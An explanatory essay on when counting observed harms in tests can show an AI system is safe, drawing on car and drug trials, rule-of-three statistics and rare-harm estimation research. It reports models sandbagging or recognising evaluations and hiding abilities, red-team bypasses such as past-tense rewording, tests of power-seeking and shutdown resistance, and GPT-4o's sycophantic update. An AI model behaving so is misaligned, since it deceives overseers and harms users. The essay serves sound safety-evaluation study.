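# When testing for observed side effects is enough to judge an AI system, and when it is not

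## What testing for observed side effects is and what it assumes

Observed-side-effect testing is a way of judging whether a system is safe by counting the harms that appear when testers run it or when a company releases it to some of its users. A side effect here is a harmful result of using a system that is not part of its purpose. The term is a descriptive phrase covering what people who work on AI call evaluations, red teaming, pilots, staged releases and monitoring, and what drug regulators call clinical trials. All of these follow the same loop of running the system, counting the harms, fixing what caused them and running it again. The loop stops when testers get a clean result (none of the harms they were counting appeared) or when the harm rate (the share of uses, or of users, in which a given harm occurs) is low enough to accept.

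In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, gives car safety as an example of a field where the loop works. Companies crash test cars, which gives them a good but imperfect idea of what happens in a real crash. Drivers then try the cars in places without much traffic, where a steering fault will probably show up while little is at stake. Some faults still get through, but the worst case is then usually a handful of accidents, a recall and a design change, which the company also tests. Karnofsky admits that he is simplifying, but the example is fair. The crash tests don't need to be perfect, largely because a car maker can still recall cars with a fault it missed.

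He puts medicine, chemistry and software in the same group. Researchers try a drug in glassware, then in animals, then in people, and in Karnofsky's view each stage predicts the next reasonably well. A few users can find most of the bugs in new software before everyone else gets it. Much of AI belongs here too: a company can find out how well a program turns speech into text before building it into a product. (The rest of the essay concerns four problems that could make a more capable AI system look safer in tests than it is.)

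### The forms the loop takes in AI

The least expensive form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to every model and score in the same way. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks for text-generating models judge single, independent pairs of question and answer. Evaluators often use another language model to do the marking. A safety benchmark might measure how often a model produces toxic text or false statements. Benchmarks are the closest equivalent in AI to a crash test because a developer can rerun them after every change to the model.

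Red teaming is less regular. A group of testers acts as an adversary and tries to provoke harm, changing its approach as it learns how the system responds. Red teams have found, for instance, that rewording a harmful request in the past tense could get past some models' safety training. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, its instructions, how many rounds it plays and what tools the model can use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. Bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

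Other forms of the loop involve ordinary users. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version of a product to a small random group, leaves everyone else on the old one, and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large enough groups probably comes from the new version. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few users first, or offers the model only through its own servers, so that it can still restrict or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A staged release has no built-in comparison between groups. Post-release monitoring means collecting evidence of harm after a system is in general use.

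These tests affect what companies do. In 2025, several developers could not rule out from their pre-release tests that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. That year, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. But Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

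Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to several causes. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, since a model can often reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. In experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to behaviour in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that some harms surface only in deployment. That may be so, but the researchers found these errors by testing for them,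 so the study is stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against testing in general.

The last cause is that nobody can foresee every way people will use a general-purpose system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, as an example of uses that emerge only after release. It adds that the data a system receives may shift and that users may change their behaviour in response to its outputs. Most assessments also look at a model in isolation, and evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon beyond basic red teaming, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

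### The drug trial as a model

People who want stricter testing of AI usually take the drug trial as their model. An article in Harvard Business Review (2021) argued that algorithms used to decide who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence should be tested before use, as drugs are before sale. It cited a system at Michigan's unemployment agency that had falsely accused 34,000 people of fraud, and proposed randomised trials overseen by an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that President Trump signed that June instead set up a voluntary system of early government access to models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing,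 according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The drug-approval model still had support in October, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

Drug trials get larger and longer with each phase. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes a first phase with 20 to 100 people over several months, in which researchers look for a tolerable dose and for acute side effects. The second phase has up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. The third has 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years and supplies most of the safety data, because a larger and longer study is more likely to reveal rare or slow side effects. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third.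 Together, these rates mean that only six or seven in every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases, though many of the others fail because they do not work rather than because they do harm.

Two features of these trials matter for the comparison with AI. First, they have a control group, which receives a placebo or the standard treatment. Some patients will have headaches or heart attacks whatever they take, and without a control group researchers cannot tell how many of these the drug caused. Second, researchers record any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant as an adverse event, whether or not the drug caused it. In a typical protocol, for the brain-injury trial *MesenchymAl stromal cells for Traumatic bRain Injury (MATRIx)*, serious events include those that result in death, hospitalisation, lasting disability or a birth defect in the patient's child. Investigators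 record the event first and judge its cause separately, so they can capture a harm that nobody predicted, provided it is medical and happens to someone they are following. A benchmark has no such open category, because its designers decide beforehand what counts as a bad answer.

Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, is the case that did most to shape the present rules. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched it in 1957 as a safer sedative, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until the ban in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. It damaged the limbs, eyes, ears and internal organs of children in the womb. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of children with malformations at 10,000 or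 more worldwide, about half of them in West Germany.

The United States escaped most of this because one FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug. She thought the safety data insufficient, and much of the evidence was anecdotal. The law at the time let a manufacturer start selling a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company had already supplied the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, and 17 affected children were born in the country. The amendments of October 1962 required the agency's approval before any sale. They also made manufacturers prove effectiveness through well-controlled studies and report serious side effects afterwards.

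Better record-keeping would not have been enough to catch thalidomide quickly. The women who took it generally found that it worked, and the harm appeared months later in their children. Britain set up a voluntary reporting system in response to the disaster, but *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* explains why even that system was bad at detecting birth defects. Mothers and children had different specialists, and many women moved house and changed doctors around the time of a first birth, so no single doctor was well placed to connect a prescription with a birth defect. British regulators therefore also insisted on testing new drugs in pregnant animals, to check for a kind of harm that the existing tests did not cover.

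### Six conditions for trusting a clean result

The examples of cars and drugs suggest six conditions that must hold before a clean test result can support a claim of safety. An easy case shows all six. Suppose a company has built a speech-to-text tool for dictating messages. The company counts the errors that change the meaning of a sentence and finds none in the final round of testing.

1. The harm was on the testers' list. Testers count harms by harm category, a kind of harm that they have defined in advance and record. With dictation the main harm is a wrong word, which anyone would think of, and testers can find wrong words by comparing the output with a transcript that a person has made.

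2. The testers ran enough trials for the harm's rate. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 words, a test on 500 words has only about a one-in-twenty chance of catching it. But people speak roughly 150 words a minute, so a single hour of recordings supplies about 9,000 words, and the company can afford hundreds of hours.

3. The harm appears within the test period. Latency is the time between first use and the first detectable harm. Here it is a few seconds.

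4. Release does not change the conditions that the testers tested. The company needs test speakers whose accents, vocabulary and background noise resemble those of its future customers. It also needs those customers to go on speaking much as before. Some will learn to speak more clearly to the tool, which if anything makes errors rarer.

5. The harm falls on the people whom the testers observe. The person who dictates a message normally reads it before sending it. An effect on people who did not use the system, or who were in the comparison group, is a spillover, and testers who watch only the users will miss it.

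6. Someone can repair what the test missed. Reversibility is how far people can undo a harm once they have found it. The user retypes the word, and the company corrects the fault in an update.

Being able to repair a mistake limits the harm it does, though it does not make the test more informative. A company that can easily undo its mistakes may therefore reasonably accept more doubt about everything else on the list. The car maker can do so because it can recall its cars. Thalidomide's makers could not undo the harm their drug did. It had plenty of users, but the harm was to their children, took months to appear, and was outside what anyone was checking.

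Whether the conditions hold depends on the use as well as on the program. Suppose a hospital uses the same dictation tool, and a doctor dictates "fifteen milligrams" but the tool writes "fifty". The error rate is the same as in the company's tests, but a busy doctor may sign the note without reading it, a nurse may act on it the next day, and the person harmed would be a patient who has never used the tool. The company's clean result, though good evidence about messages, is therefore much weaker evidence about prescriptions.

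### Harm that goes unmeasured, compounds or feeds back

Three kinds of harm are especially difficult for this method to detect. One is unmeasured harm, for which the testers have no category. A school trying out a program that corrects essays might count the wrong corrections and find very few, without ever checking whether pupils can still plan an essay on their own. Schwartz and colleagues draw a related distinction between first-order effects, the immediate outputs of a system, and second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Benchmarks measure first-order effects, so a benchmark could score the program's corrections thoroughly without testing the pupils' ability to plan.

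Harm compounds when earlier harm makes later harm larger. A trainee programmer who lets an AI assistant write whatever she finds difficult learns a little less each week, so the next week she finds more things difficult and hands over more of the work. Other harm only adds up. If a clumsy menu wastes two minutes of her time a day, it wastes twenty minutes in ten days and two hundred in a hundred, so a ten-day test is enough to predict the hundred-day total.

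The same calculation greatly underestimates harm that compounds. A harm that begins at one unit a day and grows by 5% daily totals about 12.6 units after ten days. A constant harm of one unit a day would total ten, so a tester with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. Multiplying the ten-day total by ten gives a forecast of 126 units for a hundred days, but the true total is about 2,600.

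A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change the people, data or systems that supply its later inputs. The Harvard Business Review article gives the example of a widely used algorithm that rates someone as unlikely to be a good employee. Employers turn the applicant down, and the resulting gap in employment then looks like confirmation of the rating. Feedback and compounding often occur together, but compounding concerns how the size of a harm changes over time, whereas feedback concerns how an effect returns to the system. Some feedback loops die away after a few rounds. Even if the hiring algorithm's effect never grows, testers who judge it by how often its low ratings turn out to be wrong will find few mistakes, partly because the people it rated badly never got the jobs in which they could have proved it wrong.

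## How much a clean result says about a harm that was tested for

Some harms raise none of these difficulties. The testers have defined the harm in advance, it appears in the system's answer straight away, and one bad answer doesn't change the chance of another. Wrong words in dictated messages roughly fit this description, as do a chatbot's answers to requests it should have refused. For such harms, how much a clean result shows depends mostly on how many trials the testers ran, and they can calculate it with simple algebra.

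### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in a fraction p of its conversations. Each conversation then has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and n independent conversations have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all being clean. A tester who has seen n clean conversations can ask how high p could be before such a result became implausible. The usual cut-off for "implausible" is 5%, so she solves

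(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If a harm does not appear in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, at most 5% of tests of this size would come out clean. The chance that this chatbot's rate is below 3/n also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

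Three thousand clean conversations put the rate below about one in 1,000. If people have a million conversations a day with the released chatbot, this result allows for up to 1,000 harmful ones a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test doesn't distinguish these cases well. A chatbot that does harm once in 10,000 conversations, or 100 times a day at that volume, would pass the same test about 74% of the time.

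Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. If a phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients finds no case of liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one case per 1,000 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug-safety evidence, explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of a chatbot's 3,000 test conversations were in Welsh, for example, the upper limit for Welsh speakers is 3/60, or 5%. The paper adds that regulatory guidance recommends using the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that did not appear in the trials and that doctors reported only after the drug went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, since 3/n is the highest rate that fits the evidence and the best guess may be much lower.

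*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of many trials, suggests asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. In a test of an AI system, if the grader notices only half of the harmful answers, a clean result limits the rate of noticeable harmful answers to 3/n, so the limit on the true rate doubles to 6/n.

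### How far a clean result should change a belief

A company deciding whether to release a model may want more than an upper limit. It may also want to know how strongly the test result favours the model being acceptable over its being unsafe, or the reverse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the chance of the result if the model is unsafe divided by the chance of the same result if it is acceptable.

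Call the harm rate of an unsafe model u and that of an acceptable model s. For a clean result in n trials, the ratio is

[(1 − u)/(1 − s)]ⁿ

The company multiplies its earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. Kaur sets s at half of u in most of the examples, reasoning that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

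AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial requests, has 520 prompts. If the company is using a test of that size to judge whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result is about 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%, which is a large change for a fairly small test.

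If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a model with the higher rate has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful answer, and one with the lower rate has a 77% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so the same clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. Both models would usually pass, so passing is weak evidence about which one the company has built.

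Rearranging the ratio gives the number of clean trials needed for an update of a chosen size. If t is the target ratio and r is s divided by u, then approximately

n = −ln t / [u(1 − r)]

A tenfold update takes 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 4,602 at 0.1%. Each further tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many prompts. If the company sets s at zero, so that the unsafe model is compared with a perfect one, and t at 0.05, the formula becomes the rule of three.

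The choice of s matters. Clean results on the 458 prompts favour a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by a factor of about ten, but a chatbot with a rate of 0.5% would still produce 5,000 harmful conversations a day if it had a million conversations a day. A company could therefore correctly report a tenfold update towards safety for a model that hardly anyone would call safe.

Kaur bases the target ratio on how much worse one error is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before testing, the clean result must have a ratio of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

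### What a test of affordable size can establish

Kaur's two theorems come from the same formula. If testers can run at most N independent trials, substituting N for n and solving for the harm rate gives a boundary of about −ln t / [N(1 − r)]. The first theorem is that for any harm with a rate above this boundary, a clean result can reach the target ratio within that limit, and testers can calculate the number of trials needed before they start. The second is that below the boundary no test within the limit can reach the target, however varied its prompts are. With a limit of 100,000 trials and a modest target of halving the odds, the boundary is about one in 72,000.

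The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the second theorem is in effect about how many trials a tester can run. Large developers can already run well over 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at OpenAI in which automated graders reviewed a sample of about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic. With that many trials, the boundary moves to about one in 500,000.

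A grader that misses some cases raises the lowest harm rate that a test can detect. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.0004% for 700,000 clean items, but Williams and colleagues put the lowest rate that their audit could reliably detect at about 0.003%. They assumed that the audit needed ten examples of a misbehaviour to detect it, and they allowed for up to ten types at once. Kaur points out that the harm rate in the formula depends on the scoring rule, so a stricter rule that also counts borderline answers raises the rate and can make the harm detectable in a test of feasible size.

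Public benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but much too small for rare ones. Kaur looked at eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven had the 299 items needed to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing. None had the 2,995 needed for a harm rate of 0.1%. Two of the eight measure something other than harmful answers, so the comparison is loose. Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

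Kaur works out when finding one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.1% and a safe one at 0.05%, a single harmful answer in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, whereas a clean result divides them by 1.3. The two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe model's rate is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], where n is the number of prompts and r is the safe model's rate divided by the unsafe model's. With r = 0.5, as here, that rate is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.0007% for 100,000. Below it, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result, and the gap widens quickly as the rate falls.

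Above the crossing rate, the clean result counts for more, partly because a test with just one harmful answer also points towards an acceptable model. At a harm rate of 1%, an unsafe model should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and an acceptable one two or three. Just one harmful answer is therefore more likely to come from the acceptable model, and a clean result favours that model more strongly. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce does show that the model is capable of giving it. A clean result is little evidence that the model lacks that capability, since a capable model that rarely shows the behaviour would usually pass.

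### Why a red team's success rate is the wrong number

So far the prompts have been fixed in advance. A skilled red team does better by adapting its approach as it goes. Kaur's formula still applies if we redefine u as the chance that the team succeeds against an unsafe model, and s as the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. When the harm rate is 0.1%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much.

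Another team also breaks 90% of unsafe models, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns by this team are weaker evidence than one by the first. If it broke 90% of both, its failures would carry no information at all. The two teams have the same success rate against unsafe models, and that rate is the figure that reports of red teaming usually give. (These numbers are Kaur's illustrations and do not come from real teams.)

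To use the formula, a developer has to run the red team against models whose status it already knows. One of these, the positive control, should be a model that definitely has the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the red team succeeds against them. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that they are acceptable. The new model may also recognise the test and hide an ability that the reference model displayed freely, in which case the red team's failure is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

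Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because each message is written in response to the last answer. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed.

### Forecasting from the prompts that nearly failed

A single pass or fail on a prompt shows little about how likely that prompt is to produce harm. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Two prompts can both draw refusals in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1% and the other of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast harms that did not appear in the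 test.

The first step is to estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test. In most of the experiments, the estimate was the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing.

The next step is to look at the extreme quantiles of the elicitation probability, meaning the value that only one prompt in 100 exceeds, the value that only one in 1,000 exceeds, and so on. The one-in-100,000 quantile is a reasonable estimate of the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 user prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts is too small to measure this quantile directly.

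Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the test to release by extending a straight line. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events like record floods, the far end of a distribution can take only a few shapes under fairly general conditions. They assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, and convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). If the assumption is right, a graph of the extreme quantiles' scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts is close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

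Suppose, as an invented example, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight line holds, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time, twenty times the 0.1% rate for the worst of 1,000.

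The forecast also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer among all the prompts, which can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics where the tested models should refuse to help. They used a small sample as the test and a much larger one as a stand-in for use after release. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Forecasts of the risk from the single worst prompt, based on tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, were that close 72% of the time.

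A forecast within a factor of ten is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-thousand problem. However, the average error for the worst prompt was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ten.

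Jones and colleagues also tested the method on power-seeking and resistance to being switched off, using 100,000 sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions. Its forecasts were again more accurate than the simpler method's, although a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

These forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Popular models receive billions of prompts, so a real forecast might have to extend much further, using a line fitted to ten points.

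### Estimating rare harms with fewer trials

The main practical difficulty with elicitation probabilities is that measuring them over whole answers takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured them by direct sampling, drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests in a standard benchmark from each of five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but their order reversed once each request had been repeated about 1,000 times.

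Their more efficient method is importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the chance of rare events. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect answers from that version, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version writes a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not use it on most commercial models.

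Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, had four models answer about 90 prompts three times each, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times each. In the longer test, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts. Multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of uses gives the number of failures to expect after release, but that number depends heavily on what counts as a failure. When only harmful answers counted, Google's Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11 when failures to refuse were also counted, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish was counted as well.

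In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask how to tell a model that is right 99.999% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes about ten million trials if the testers choose inputs at random. Their method needs fewer trials because failures tend to cluster. They made about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

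Kim and colleagues' method learns which inputs cause failures, tests those more often, and corrects for having done so, much as Angell and colleagues correct for their unsafe model. In one case it needed 156 times fewer trials than random testing, though elsewhere the saving was about 17-fold at best and often much smaller. The method depends on failures being clustered and on the early trials finding at least a few of them. Harmful behaviour may cluster in the same way, but Kim and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

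*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior from a model's answers alone, so its method also works on commercial models. The method scores each answer by severity, keeps the worst fraction, looks for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, an answer that first appears after three rounds has a probability of about one in 1,000. The researchers used the method to estimate the chance of extremely long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 trials.

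Eshra and colleagues generate the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and using a different model for this step can change the results substantially. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in real use. This makes the method more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how many users will be harmed.

All of these are estimates, and any of them could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower limit on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. This limit is certain to be correct, given the rule for what counts as harmful. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible answers form a branching tree, and the probability of any branch is the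 product of the probabilities along it. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful branches and add up the probabilities of the ones they find. The true chance must be at least this total, because any harmful branches they missed could only add to it.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling on the test prompts found nothing harmful and could not rule out a rate of zero. The tree search usually found a lower limit above zero, though the limits ranged from about one in a million down to 10⁻³⁴. A behaviour with a probability of 10⁻³⁴ would never occur in practice, so a lower limit above zero is not in itself a reason for concern. A lower limit also cannot show that a model is safe. It is useful when a company wants to say that its model never does something, because a tester can use it to prove otherwise.

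### What these calculations assume

The rule of three and Kaur's formula assume that the test inputs resemble real use, that the trials are independent, and that the harm rate stays constant. The newer methods relax some of this, but mostly by putting a different assumption in its place. (They also all need someone to have defined the harm.)

A clean result on one set of prompts sets no limit on the harm rate for a different set. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This difference may not matter for deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks are meant to imitate and ordinary queries do not represent.

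Williams and colleagues have more direct evidence because they could observe models after release. OpenAI tests each new model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On extremist content, four successive models had a failure rate of 0.0% in these tests. In real use, their failure rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers. These rates are so low that a test of ordinary size might well have missed the changes, even with perfectly representative prompts. Williams and colleagues also checked how easily a model can recognise other kinds of evaluation, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests for scheming. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

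Their remedy is to take real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. In predicting the rates themselves, it did no better on average across all 20 categories than assuming no change from the previous model, and in the worst case the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they think engineers can fix.

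Test prompts are not independent when they are variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each new version adds less evidence than an independent prompt would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153, and the limit from the rule of three would rise from 0.6% to 2%. The correction is approximate, but a clean result on clustered prompts is always weaker evidence than a clean result on the same number of independent ones.

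Repeating a single prompt many times gives good evidence about that prompt but very little about any other. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of their requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 19% with the worst rewording but about one in a million with the original wording, so testing the original 10,000 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

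The rule of three still applies when the rate of harm varies from prompt to prompt, as long as testers sample at random from the same mix of prompts that users will send. It then gives an upper bound on the average rate over that mix. But if all the harm falls on the 1% of users who make a certain kind of request, their rate is a hundred times the average.

The mix and the system have to stay the same after the test, and often they don't. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during the life of a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to its models after release. The assumption fails more seriously when the rate rises the longer someone uses the system, because new users in a short test would all be at the low end.

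The table below shows how many clean trials a tester needs if all three assumptions hold. The tenfold update compares a model with the harm rate shown to an acceptable model with half that rate.

| Harm rate | Harmful conversations a day, at a million a day | Clean trials to put the rate below this with 95% confidence | Clean trials for a tenfold update towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 299 | 458 |
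| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 299,572 | 460,514 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

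## Choosing what to count, and finding harms no one chose to measure

All of these calculations start from a harm someone has already defined. A tester can run a million trials and learn nothing about a harm the grader doesn't look for, and the trials can even mislead her if that harm raises the scores. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it was using in ChatGPT.

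### The GPT-4o update

The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

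OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which run the model on stored questions without any users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. In-house experts talked to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use.

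OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. They probably did, since people often enjoy being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model may well get better ratings. Testing with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely without giving OpenAI any more reason to doubt the update.

Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to choose between good numbers and a few people's misgivings, and it relied on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

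Sycophancy was already a known harm. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers at the company were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the process for approving a release did not yet include their work. That process had no test for sycophancy and no rule that a bad result should stop the release. The case is weaker evidence for unforeseeable harms than it may seem, because OpenAI had foreseen this one.

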